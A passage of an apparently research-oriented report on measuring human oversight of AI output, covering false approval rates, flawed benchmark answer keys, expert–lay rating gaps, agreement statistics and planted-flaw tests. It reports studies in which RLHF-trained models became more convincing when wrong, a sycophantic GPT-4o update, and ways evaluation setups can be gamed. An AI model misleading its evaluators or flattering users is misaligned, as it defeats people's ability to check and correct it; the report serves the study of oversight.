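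The larger gap is that Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would approve those answers. They argue that a model probably has to learn to fool the reward model before it can fool people. This is plausible, but a model can become more accurate overall and more convincing when it is wrong.

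Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique (2025) that they had deliberately given the reward model limited information, because real people with little time cannot check a long article either. They still considered the effect unintended, because they had not instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also defended the shortened stories as realistic, since common training software cuts long texts and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They accepted that the leading AI companies may have enough.

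The reply makes a reasonable case for studying a reward model that can't check the facts. It is less convincing as a defence of the paper, which described its training as standard RLHF and did not mention that the stories were hidden or shortened. In the earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite as precedent, judges who could not read the story had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. Both sides agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people. The experiment is good evidence that this happens when the reward can't track the truth, but weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

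The dispute does not invalidate the human measurements. Evaluators had access to the passages, judged real outputs and approved many more of the wrong ones after the model was trained. The false approval rate worked as an indicator because it showed that one model's errors were harder to spot than another's, whatever the cause.

But the dispute also shows how much an experiment's setup can affect the indicator. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could train a test model only on tasks where the reward model has all the relevant information, while its commercial model also learns from tasks where the reward model does not. A researcher who wanted an alarming result could hide that information. The safeguard is to test outputs from the model actually in use and to publish what information the model, the reward model and the evaluators each had. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including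 Fluri, argue more broadly in *Position* (2026) that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

### Errors in the answer key

A test with known answers depends on those answers being right. In 2026, two well-known benchmarks turned out to have far more errors than their makers had thought.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in the announcement, *FrontierMath*, that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together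 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The early and late figures are not strictly comparable, because the collection grew in between and a correction need not mean that the answer was wrong, but expert review had still missed many errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that AI models' scores rose after the corrections. This suggests that errors in the old answer key had caused some correct answers to be marked wrong.

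SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that ask a model to fix real problems in open-source software. Automatic tests decide whether each fix works. OpenAI produced the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and removing those judged faulty. In February 2026, the company re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

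The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that checked for details the task did not require. One test failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. Another 18.8% of tasks had tests for extra features. In one case, the tests covered three problems when the description covered only one.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that a model often failed. If all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the full set would be faulty. But an audit of failed tasks is poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, since models tend to pass those tasks. OpenAI dropped the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks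 were broken too.

Errors in the answer key make good evaluators look worse than they are. If the key is wrong on 10% of outputs, an evaluator who judges every output correctly scores 90%. If the key's errors are unrelated to the evaluator's mistakes, someone with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%. Someone who guesses still scores 50%, so the measured gap between the two shrinks from 30 points to 24.

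Mistakes in the answer key can affect the false approval rate far more when the model is usually right. Suppose a model produces 2,000 outputs, of which 1,900 are correct, and the key wrongly marks 5% of the correct ones as errors. The key then lists 195 errors, 95 of which are correct outputs. A perfect evaluator approves those 95 and gets a false approval rate of 49%. A better model makes fewer real errors, so the key's mistakes make up a larger share of the errors it lists.

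A wrong answer key also favours evaluators who make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. In the SWE-bench example, a reviewer who insisted on the function name `get_annotation` would agree with the tests and so score higher than one who correctly approved a different solution.

A developer could game this test by checking the answer key only when evaluators disagree with it. Suppose evaluators approve an output that the key marks as wrong. The developer has a second expert review it, finds a fault in the key and counts the approval as correct. If nobody rechecks the outputs on which evaluators and key agreed, any errors they share still count as successes. To prevent this, experts should audit a random sample of the key, including items where evaluators agreed with it, without being told what the evaluators decided. The developer should also publish the results under both the original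 and corrected keys.

Another problem with public benchmarks is that models may have memorized the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some SWE-bench tasks or solutions from memory. A model that has memorized answers gets more tasks right than it would on new work, so its outputs on the benchmark are not typical of its usual work. Evaluators may be able to look up the answers too. Newly written private tasks avoid both problems, as long as the developer has the resources to check them properly.

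### Raising accuracy with more correct outputs

Even when the answer key is perfect, the easiest way to raise evaluators' measured accuracy is to give them more correct outputs. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. They are lenient and miss most errors, but they can sometimes tell good work from bad.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Evaluators' accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything | Discrimination |
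|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 30 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 30 points |
| 95% | 87.5% | 95% | 30 points |

The evaluators are equally good in every row. Their accuracy rises by 22.5 points only because more of the outputs belong to the group they judge well. In the last row, an evaluator who approved everything without reading it would score higher than they did.

Accuracy rises with the share of correct outputs whenever the approval rates for correct and wrong outputs add up to more than 100%, as they do for lenient evaluators. It may not rise for strict ones. People who approve 60% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones also have a discrimination of 30 points, but their accuracy falls from 65% to 60.5% as the share of correct outputs rises from 50% to 95%. A developer who wanted a high score would therefore combine lenient evaluators with mostly correct outputs.

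This can happen unintentionally, because better models produce more correct outputs. Suppose a company tests its evaluators on one model that is right half the time and a later one that is right 95% of the time. The later model's errors are more convincing, so the evaluators' false approval rate rises from 60% to 80%, while their approval of correct outputs stays at 90%. Their discrimination falls from 30 points to 10, but their accuracy rises from 65% to 86.5%.

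To prevent this, a developer can test every model on a sample in which half the outputs are correct, and report the approval rates for correct and wrong outputs separately. Similarly, Wen and colleagues included, among the 250 questions in each setting, 100 that both versions of the model got right and 100 that both got wrong. They then reweighted the results to estimate approval and error rates for typical outputs.

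Evaluators who notice that half the outputs in a balanced sample are wrong may become more suspicious than they would be in their normal work, where nearly everything is right. A second test with the usual share of correct outputs would show whether they do, but a developer has to collect about 2,000 outputs to get 100 errors from a model that is right 95% of the time.

### Easier conditions and selective scoring

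A developer who tests evaluators on old outputs, which somebody has already checked, may be giving them easier errors than they now face. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. A company that reused those programs to assess evaluators of the retrained model would have reported a false approval rate of about 30%, when the real one was about 48%. The check is to draw the test outputs at random from the current model's work on the type of task where the company relies on human judgment. (Tasks with known answers may still differ from tasks without them, which random sampling can't fix.)

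Time limits can change the result in either direction. Wen and colleagues point out that the public ratings companies use to train and advertise models often come from untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on each judgment. A test that allowed half an hour would measure what people could do under better conditions, while a critic who allowed thirty seconds would learn little about a company whose reviewers take an hour. The developer should record how long people spend on real evaluations and use the median as the limit. It could also run the test at several limits and publish all the results to show whether more time helps.

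The evaluators in a test may also have had more preparation than the people who do the real work. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators ten practice items and then removed those who did badly, which shrank the freelance group from 45 to 35 and the programming group from 20 to 10. Among the freelancers, they especially removed people who agreed blindly with the model. Removing them made sense in an experiment about whether careful people can be misled, but it lowers the false approval rate. If the ten freelancers had stayed and approved every wrong answer, the 41.0% false approval rate before RLHF would have been about 54%.

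A company could go further and train the evaluators on the types of error that appear in the test. Their scores would then reflect that practice, and they might do no better on unfamiliar errors. To guard against both problems, the company should select and train the test evaluators exactly as it does its everyday raters, report results for everyone it recruited, and include types of error that the training did not cover.

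A developer can also choose how to count "unsure" verdicts. Suppose evaluators see 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. They approve 60 of the correct outputs, reject 10 and are unsure about 30. They approve 40 of the wrong ones, reject 30 and are unsure about 30.

| How "unsure" is counted | False approval rate | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a rejection | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
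| As an approval | 70% | 60% | 20 points |
| Dropped | 57% | 64% | 29 points |

Dropping these verdicts raises accuracy and discrimination because it removes the outputs that people found hardest to judge. Counting these verdicts as rejections gives the lowest false approval rate. A developer who chose the method after seeing the results could make any one of the three measures look better, but not all three at once.

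Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving, which partly explains the low false approval rate in their QuALITY control experiment. The models in that experiment were trained on the true answers but wrote unconvincing arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Payment can also change how often evaluators say this. In the programming task, they earned $2 for saying they were unsure and the same $2 for being wrong with 75% confidence, so they lost nothing by guessing at that confidence. The researchers designed the payments to discourage "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

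The best check is for the developer to publish the number of approvals, rejections and "unsure" verdicts separately for correct and wrong outputs, so that readers can calculate each version of the figure themselves. In the main figure, the developer should count "unsure" verdicts according to what it does with those outputs. They are approvals if it releases the outputs unless somebody objects, but not if it sends them to a second reviewer.

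## Gaps between expert and non-expert judgments

For much of the work AI systems do, nobody has written an answer key, so a developer cannot test evaluators against known answers. The developer can still ask experts and non-experts to judge the same outputs and see where they disagree. If non-experts approve medical advice that doctors reject, the non-experts' ratings have probably stopped tracking the quality of such advice.

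The gap between experts and non-experts can be measured in accuracy or in agreement. The accuracy gap is the difference between how often experts and non-experts are right, so measuring it still requires known answers. The agreement gap is the difference between how often two experts agree with each other and how often a non-expert agrees with an expert, which can be calculated from their verdicts alone. The non-expert rate means little without the expert–expert rate. For example, if non-experts agree with an expert on 68% of outputs and two experts agree with each other on only 70%, there is hardly any gap.

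### GPQA and the gap in accuracy

The best-known gap in accuracy comes from GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted questions that people outside the field could not answer even with a search engine, and produced them as follows:

1. Someone who had a PhD in the field, or was studying for one, wrote a question.
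2. A second expert in the field answered it and suggested changes, and the writer revised it.
3. A third expert answered the revised question.
4. Three non-experts tried it. They were experts in other fields, and they could use the whole web except for AI assistants.

The experts who checked the questions got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-experts got 34% right, nine points better than guessing, although they spent an average of over half an hour on each question.

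GPQA's procedure helped create this gap by giving question writers bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. The result therefore shows that such questions exist, but not how common they are. GPQA also tested whether people could answer questions, which is a different skill from judging an answer that a model has written.

GPQA is now mainly a test of models. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. By late 2025, the leading models scored above 90% on that subset.

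In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site and asked four physicians to rate the answers' accuracy. Laypeople then read some of the answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, but also 87% of the low-accuracy ones. If the physicians' ratings are treated as correct, laypeople were 8 percentage points more likely to accept a high-accuracy answer than a low-accuracy one.

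The physicians' ratings may not have been a neutral standard, however, because the physicians appear to have known that an AI wrote the answers. In a follow-up experiment, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while ratings from a second group who did not know the source showed no significant difference. Some of the 87% may therefore be answers that the physicians marked down too harshly. In any comparison of this kind, neither the experts nor the non-experts should know where an output came from.

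### Agreement corrected for chance

Percent agreement is misleading when evaluators approve nearly everything. Suppose raters A and B judge the same 1,000 outputs and each approves 95% of them.

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| A rejects | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 outputs, or 92%. But if both had picked their 50 rejections at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5%, because 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much better than chance the agreement is:

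*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here *κ* = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative value. The table shows why the value is so low. When A rejects an output, B rejects it too only one time in five.

Real expert panels show the same pattern. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts looked for flaws in 85 exam questions. For several flaws that were rare or a matter of opinion, the experts' percentage agreement was moderate to high, but a version of kappa for three or more raters was low or negative. *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* reports that 65% to 79% of trained clinicians' ratings on four qualities of AI answers were favorable.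 The intraclass correlations, which measure how far the raters' scores reflect differences between the answers, ran from −0.18 to 0.05. One clinician's preference between answers therefore barely predicted a colleague's. The answers may have been about equally good, which would also produce correlations near zero.

Kappa can change even when the raters don't, because it depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. Suppose two raters each approve 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If half the outputs are wrong, the raters agree on 67% of all outputs and kappa is 0.27. If only 5% are wrong, agreement rises to about 80% but kappa falls to 0.11. A developer who tracks kappa from one model to the next should therefore keep the share of wrong outputs constant where it can, as with accuracy.

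### Expert and lay ratings of the same outputs

Newer studies have compared experts and non-experts on work with no answer key. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined emotional support from GPT-5.6. The model wrote three replies to each of 30 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice: one with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. Ninety-four American adults checked the replies for nine behaviours, with about three people assessing each reply. Two raters from a university counselling programme did the same for 60 of the 90 replies, without knowing which persona the model had used.

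The behaviours fell into three groups: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of it, including who is to blame. Endorsement can sound kind while strengthening a mistaken belief, so it is the behaviour a developer would most want raters to notice. The table compares the lay raters' majority verdict with the trained raters' verdict in cases where both trained raters agreed.

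| | Lay raters reported it when present | Lay raters reported it when absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorsement | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

Chi and colleagues call endorsement a blind spot because lay raters found only 18 of 30 confirmed instances. But the values in the last column, calculated from their figures, are almost the same for all three groups. The lay majority distinguished endorsement from its absence about as well as it did soothing, but missed more cases because it was less willing to report endorsement. If this is right, clearer instructions on when to report it might recover some of the missed cases without replacing the raters. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Individual lay raters also hardly agreed on endorsement, with an intraclass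 correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.29 for soothing.

The trained raters also had trouble agreeing on endorsement. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The detection figures exclude every case on which the trained raters disagreed, so they probably exclude the hardest ones.

Questions about overall quality did not reveal the behaviour. Lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, although across the full set of almost 9,000 replies the friend agreed with the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often. (OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after user approval had helped to encourage the flattery.)

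Experts and laypeople can also reach opposite verdicts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed pairs of short literary excerpts to 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. In each pair, a trained writer and an AI had each imitated the same famous author, and readers did not know which excerpt was which. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, experts chose the AI's excerpt as better written about 27% of the time and general readers about 57% of the time (converted from the paper's odds ratios).

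This gap is harder to interpret than a gap in medicine. The general readers hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.08), which Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute to varied tastes. Liking a cliché is not an error in the way that accepting a wrong dose is. Whether the general readers' ratings failed depends on whether the developer wanted to please them or to produce literature that experts consider good.

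Expert and non-expert ratings are also hard to compare unless both groups answer the same question. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians about the quality and empathy of AI replies, but asked laypeople how satisfied they were. Clinicians rated replies about endocrinology highest, while laypeople rated those about cardiology highest, which the paper presents as a mismatch. But laypeople's satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error.

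### When the gap closes

Chakrabarty and colleagues repeated their comparison after fine-tuning ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Expert readers preferred the AI's excerpts 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. The gap shrank from about 30 points to 12, mostly because the experts' preferences changed.

One explanation is that the writing improved. The earlier excerpts contained more clichés, and the paper's analysis suggests that the training removed them instead of just disguising them. Another is that the experts had been marking down anything that read like AI, and could no longer recognise it. An automatic detector had identified 97% of the earlier excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the later ones, and before the extra training, experts liked an excerpt less the more detectable it was. Without an independent measure of literary quality, the gap alone cannot settle which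 explanation is right. (The expert readers had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own.)

The same ambiguity would affect a developer who reported a closing gap as good news. The false approval rates below are invented.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Later model, non-experts improved | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
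| Later model, experts now fail too | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

In the last row, human evaluation has got much worse, but the gap is as small as in the row above it. A developer should therefore always publish both groups' rates alongside the gap. Without an answer key, the developer can't calculate those rates, and a closing gap proves very little.

The case in the last row is more likely when models outperform experts. Suppose an expert would answer 70% of a set of questions correctly and a model 90%, and their errors are unrelated. On 34 of every 100 questions exactly one of them is right, and on 27 of those it is the model. A developer that treats the expert's answers as the standard will count those 27 correct answers as errors. An expert who notices that the model is usually right when they disagree may start to defer to it, which would close the gap with non-experts who already do.

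### Experts who agree and are wrong

Checking whether experts still agree with each other can be a very poor way to tell if their judgment is failing, as Dooskin (2026) shows in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*. The paper concerns A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. The visitors' behaviour decides the winner, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

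Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience running tests that compare an original page with a changed version looked at 50 such pairs and predicted the winners. The original page had won half of the tests, and every result was statistically significant. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time. Their high-confidence predictions were about as accurate, at 49.3%, and a majority vote of all fifteen got 24 of the 50 right.

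Yet the practitioners' average kappa with one another was 0.53. If each of them chose the two versions about equally often, two practitioners would have agreed on roughly three quarters of the pairs. Random guessing would have produced a kappa near zero. They seem to have shared a theory about what makes a page sell, but it had no detectable connection with actual sales.

A majority vote corrects only scattered mistakes. If fifteen people were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 79% of the time. Shared errors survive the vote. The standard formula for the number of independent opinions in a group is

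*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of people and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. With *n* = 15 and *ρ* = 0.54, the panel was worth about 1.8 independent practitioners.

Dooskin's company sells an AI tool for making these predictions, and the paper labels the human test exploratory. Fifty pairs are also too few to rule out a little skill, and predicting A/B test results from pictures of the pages is unusually hard. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 out of 8. Still, one clear case is enough to show that experienced people can agree with each other and know nothing useful. Non-experts who had read the same marketing advice might have agreed with these practitioners just as often. The gap between experts and non-experts would then have been close to zero, even though neither group's judgments carried any information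 about the test results.

A gap in agreement between experts and laypeople can also disappear because the experts disagree so much with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists judged mental-health replies using shared instructions, and their intraclass correlation was only 0.295 even on the quality they judged most consistently. They disagreed most over replies about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong approval could do the most damage. When experts agree this little with each other, laypeople's agreement with them can hardly be much lower.

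Averaging experts' scores can hide how much the experts disagree. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* used 16 expert raters, and the average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.158. An AI judge matched the experts' mean score much better than that, which the paper counts in the judge's favour. But a mean of 16 people's scores is much steadier than one person's, so almost any sensible judge will match it better than two individuals match each other. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) made a fairer comparison with paid online workers by measuring how well each worker matched the mean of the others. The AI judge still matched better, at 0.58 against 0.32. A developer who compares non-experts with an expert average should likewise compare each expert with the average of the remaining experts.

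### Choosing who counts as an expert

The gap shrinks if the experts have little expertise in what they are judging. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) tested an AI system that writes literature reviews, and its main text refers to "domain experts". According to an appendix, these were three AI researchers who judged reviews on all 30 topics, including nine outside computer science. They did not have to verify every technical claim. The paper deserves credit for disclosing this, but someone who read only the main text would probably assume the judges were specialists in the topics.

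The choice of specialists can determine whether a gap appears. In *Generics in science communication*, psychologists and biomedical researchers thought scientific conclusions applied less widely than laypeople did, while experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. Pooling all the experts would have made the difference look smaller. A developer should state each expert's qualifications for the items they judged, test them on a few questions from that subject with known answers, and report the specialists' results separately.

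Recruiting "non-experts" who know the subject also narrows the gap, just as it makes a sandwiching result look better. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated two replies, and 224 users also took part, 37.1% of whom had a degree in a health-related field. That is fine for a survey of users, but it would be a poor sample for finding out what people without medical knowledge miss. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) limited its 131 lay judges to college-educated people with a perfect acceptance record on the recruitment site. Developers should draw the non-experts at random from the people who supply their everyday ratings, and report the results by subject background.

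A developer could also run a pilot and keep only the experts who agree with each other. Suppose ten psychiatrists split six to four over how firmly an AI should direct a suicidal user to emergency services. Two of them picked at random would agree 47% of the time. If the developer dismisses the four, the remaining panel is unanimous, and the published standard looks settled even though the experts disagreed. The developer might even keep whichever side agrees with its own contractors. Pilots are useful for removing people who misunderstand the task, but the developer should choose experts by their accuracy on items with known answers, not by whether they agree. It should also publish how many people it dismissed and how they voted.

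### Choosing what counts as agreement

Removing disputed items can make an automatic scoring system appear to match expert judgment more closely. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared such a system with experts' rankings of AI-written research reports. The experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time. On individual reports, the correlation between the automatic scores and the rankings was 0.25 for all the data and 0.36 for only the items on which the experts agreed. The paper reports both figures. A developer who published only the second would be hiding the items on which human judgment was most likely to be failing. Anyone who removes disputed items should report how many there were and give the result with and without them.

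Raw agreement can also easily make an evaluation look more reliable than it is, as the example with 92% agreement showed. Hwang and colleagues list six benchmarks for AI research reports that rely on people choosing between reports. Four give the agreement between human raters as a plain percentage, from 55% to 84%, one gives a kappa of 0.87, and one gives no figure. Readers can't rank these results, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how many choices the raters had and how often they used each one. Kappa helps, but the full table of verdicts is better, because it lets readers calculate kappa and see whether the raters ever rejected the same outputs.

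Finally, the gap can shrink because both groups use the same AI assistant. Suppose that of 100 wrong outputs, experts working alone would approve 20 and non-experts 60. If both groups then follow the advice of an assistant that misses 50 of the errors, each group approves 50. The gap falls from 40 points to zero, even though the experts now approve 30 more wrong outputs than before. Using two different assistants may not help much. In Dooskin's study, AI judges built on different models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but each had a kappa of only about 0.2 with the real results. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) found a similar pattern when people and language models sorted 2,210 messages into categories. The models agreed with each other about as well as people did, but agreed noticeably less with people.

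As in sandwiching, evaluators should first judge every output without AI advice, so that the developer can report the gap between experts and non-experts both before and after the advice. The developer also needs some experts who work without an AI assistant throughout. Asking remote raters not to use one is probably not enough now that chatbots are so easy to open, so at least part of the panel should work under supervision.

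## Planting flaws and counting how many go unnoticed

A planted flaw is an error that an experimenter deliberately inserts into an output and records. Reviewers then examine the output, and the catch rate is the share of planted flaws they find. This works without an answer key because the experimenter doesn't need to know whether the original output was correct. For example, deleting the control group from an AI-written research plan makes the plan worse, whatever its other merits.

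A careful test has five steps:

1. The developer draws outputs from the model in use and sets some of them aside unaltered.
2. Someone who will not review the outputs inserts a flaw into each of the others and records what it is.
3. A second person confirms that the flaw is real and that a reviewer could find it from the material provided.
4. Reviewers examine altered and unaltered outputs together, without knowing which is which.
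5. Someone compares the reviewers' comments with the record and counts both the catches and the false alarms.

The catch rate is the share of a known number of planted flaws that reviewers find. In everyday review the number of flaws is unknown, so the override rate can fall either because the work improved or because reviewers stopped looking.

### Seeded bugs and doctored papers

Software engineers call this practice error seeding. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s. A colleague would add bugs to a program before testers searched it, and the share of added bugs the testers found would be used to estimate how many of the original bugs they had missed.

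Medical editors later ran a similar test on peer reviewers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the BMJ had accepted and added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Reviewers did no better when the authors' names were hidden from them or when they were asked to sign their reports.

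For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a small effect.

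Experienced reviewers were therefore missing about seven in ten major errors long before they had AI output to check. A low catch rate on AI-written work is not by itself evidence that the work has become too hard for people to check. Better evidence would be that the same reviewers catch a smaller share of flaws in AI work than in comparable human work, or that their catch rate falls from one model to the next even though the planted flaws are no harder to find.

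### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Error seeding also gives an estimate of how many real flaws there were:

real flaws ≈ real flaws found ÷ catch rate on planted flaws.

Suppose a colleague plants 20 flaws in a large piece of code. Reviewers catch 15 of them, or 75%, and also find 30 flaws that nobody planted. If they catch real flaws at the same rate, those 30 are 75% of the real flaws, so the code had 40 and the reviewers missed 10. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging some fish and seeing what share of a later catch has tags.

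If reviewers catch real flaws only half as often as planted ones, they catch 37.5% of them, so the 30 real flaws they reported came from a total of 80 and they missed 50. The test can't reveal this, because reviewers who caught both kinds equally often could also report 15 planted flaws and 30 real ones. This is a particular worry with models trained on human approval, because that training favours errors people overlook, and testers can plant only errors that somebody has thought of.

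Small numbers and false alarms add further uncertainty. With 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 51% to 91%, so the number of real flaws could be anywhere from 33 to 59, even if planted and real flaws are equally hard to find. If 6 of the 30 supposed flaws are sound code that a reviewer misread, the estimate drops from 40 to 32.

Flaws that surface later, through crashes or users' complaints, provide a partial check on the estimate. If the estimate was 10 missed flaws and 25 appear over the following year, the planted flaws were probably too easy to find. If only three appear, the developer has learned less, because some flaws never cause visible trouble.

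### Bugs written to slip past an AI critic

In 2024, OpenAI used planted flaws to train and test CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that points out problems in code. The models are old now, but McAleese and colleagues describe the planting in unusual detail.

Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, edited subtle bugs into it, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critic and for the research team. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no trivial traces.

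CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular programming libraries, for example), and lastly to the difficulty of some bugs.

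The advantage was smaller on naturally occurring bugs, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and had learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them, so the test on planted bugs overstated its performance. A rater had already caught all of the natural bugs, and they were less severe on average than the planted ones. Neither set measures how often reviewers catch natural bugs that the first rater missed, which are the ones that matter most here.

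The critic's search through "flawless" ChatGPT training data came closer to those bugs. Wherever it reported a problem, McAleese and colleagues asked a person to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is an imperfect measure of missed flaws, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had criticised, and a convincing but mistaken critique could have lowered some of the ratings. It still suggests that a second rater without a critique misses many real flaws.

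Success with planted bugs also did not carry over to a harder test with known answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The critic's comments did not significantly change their accuracy.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on a newer kind of work, in which an AI agent writes a program and edits the file itself. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several had noticed their own careless checking only when something went visibly wrong, so the experiment compared flaws with a visible symptom to flaws without one.

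The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old. Six rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect. A silent defect broke one of the stated requirements but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. A blatant defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong.

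Participants had to pass the checks before moving on and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three programs had performed.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task.

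| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Build class attendance lists | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
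| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different at the last step | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The hardest defect came from a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed such large differences in difficulty during their pilot. Under the error-seeding estimate, a reviewer who had found 30 real flaws would appear to have missed 10 if the catch rate came from the billing task, and 330 if it came from the class-times task.

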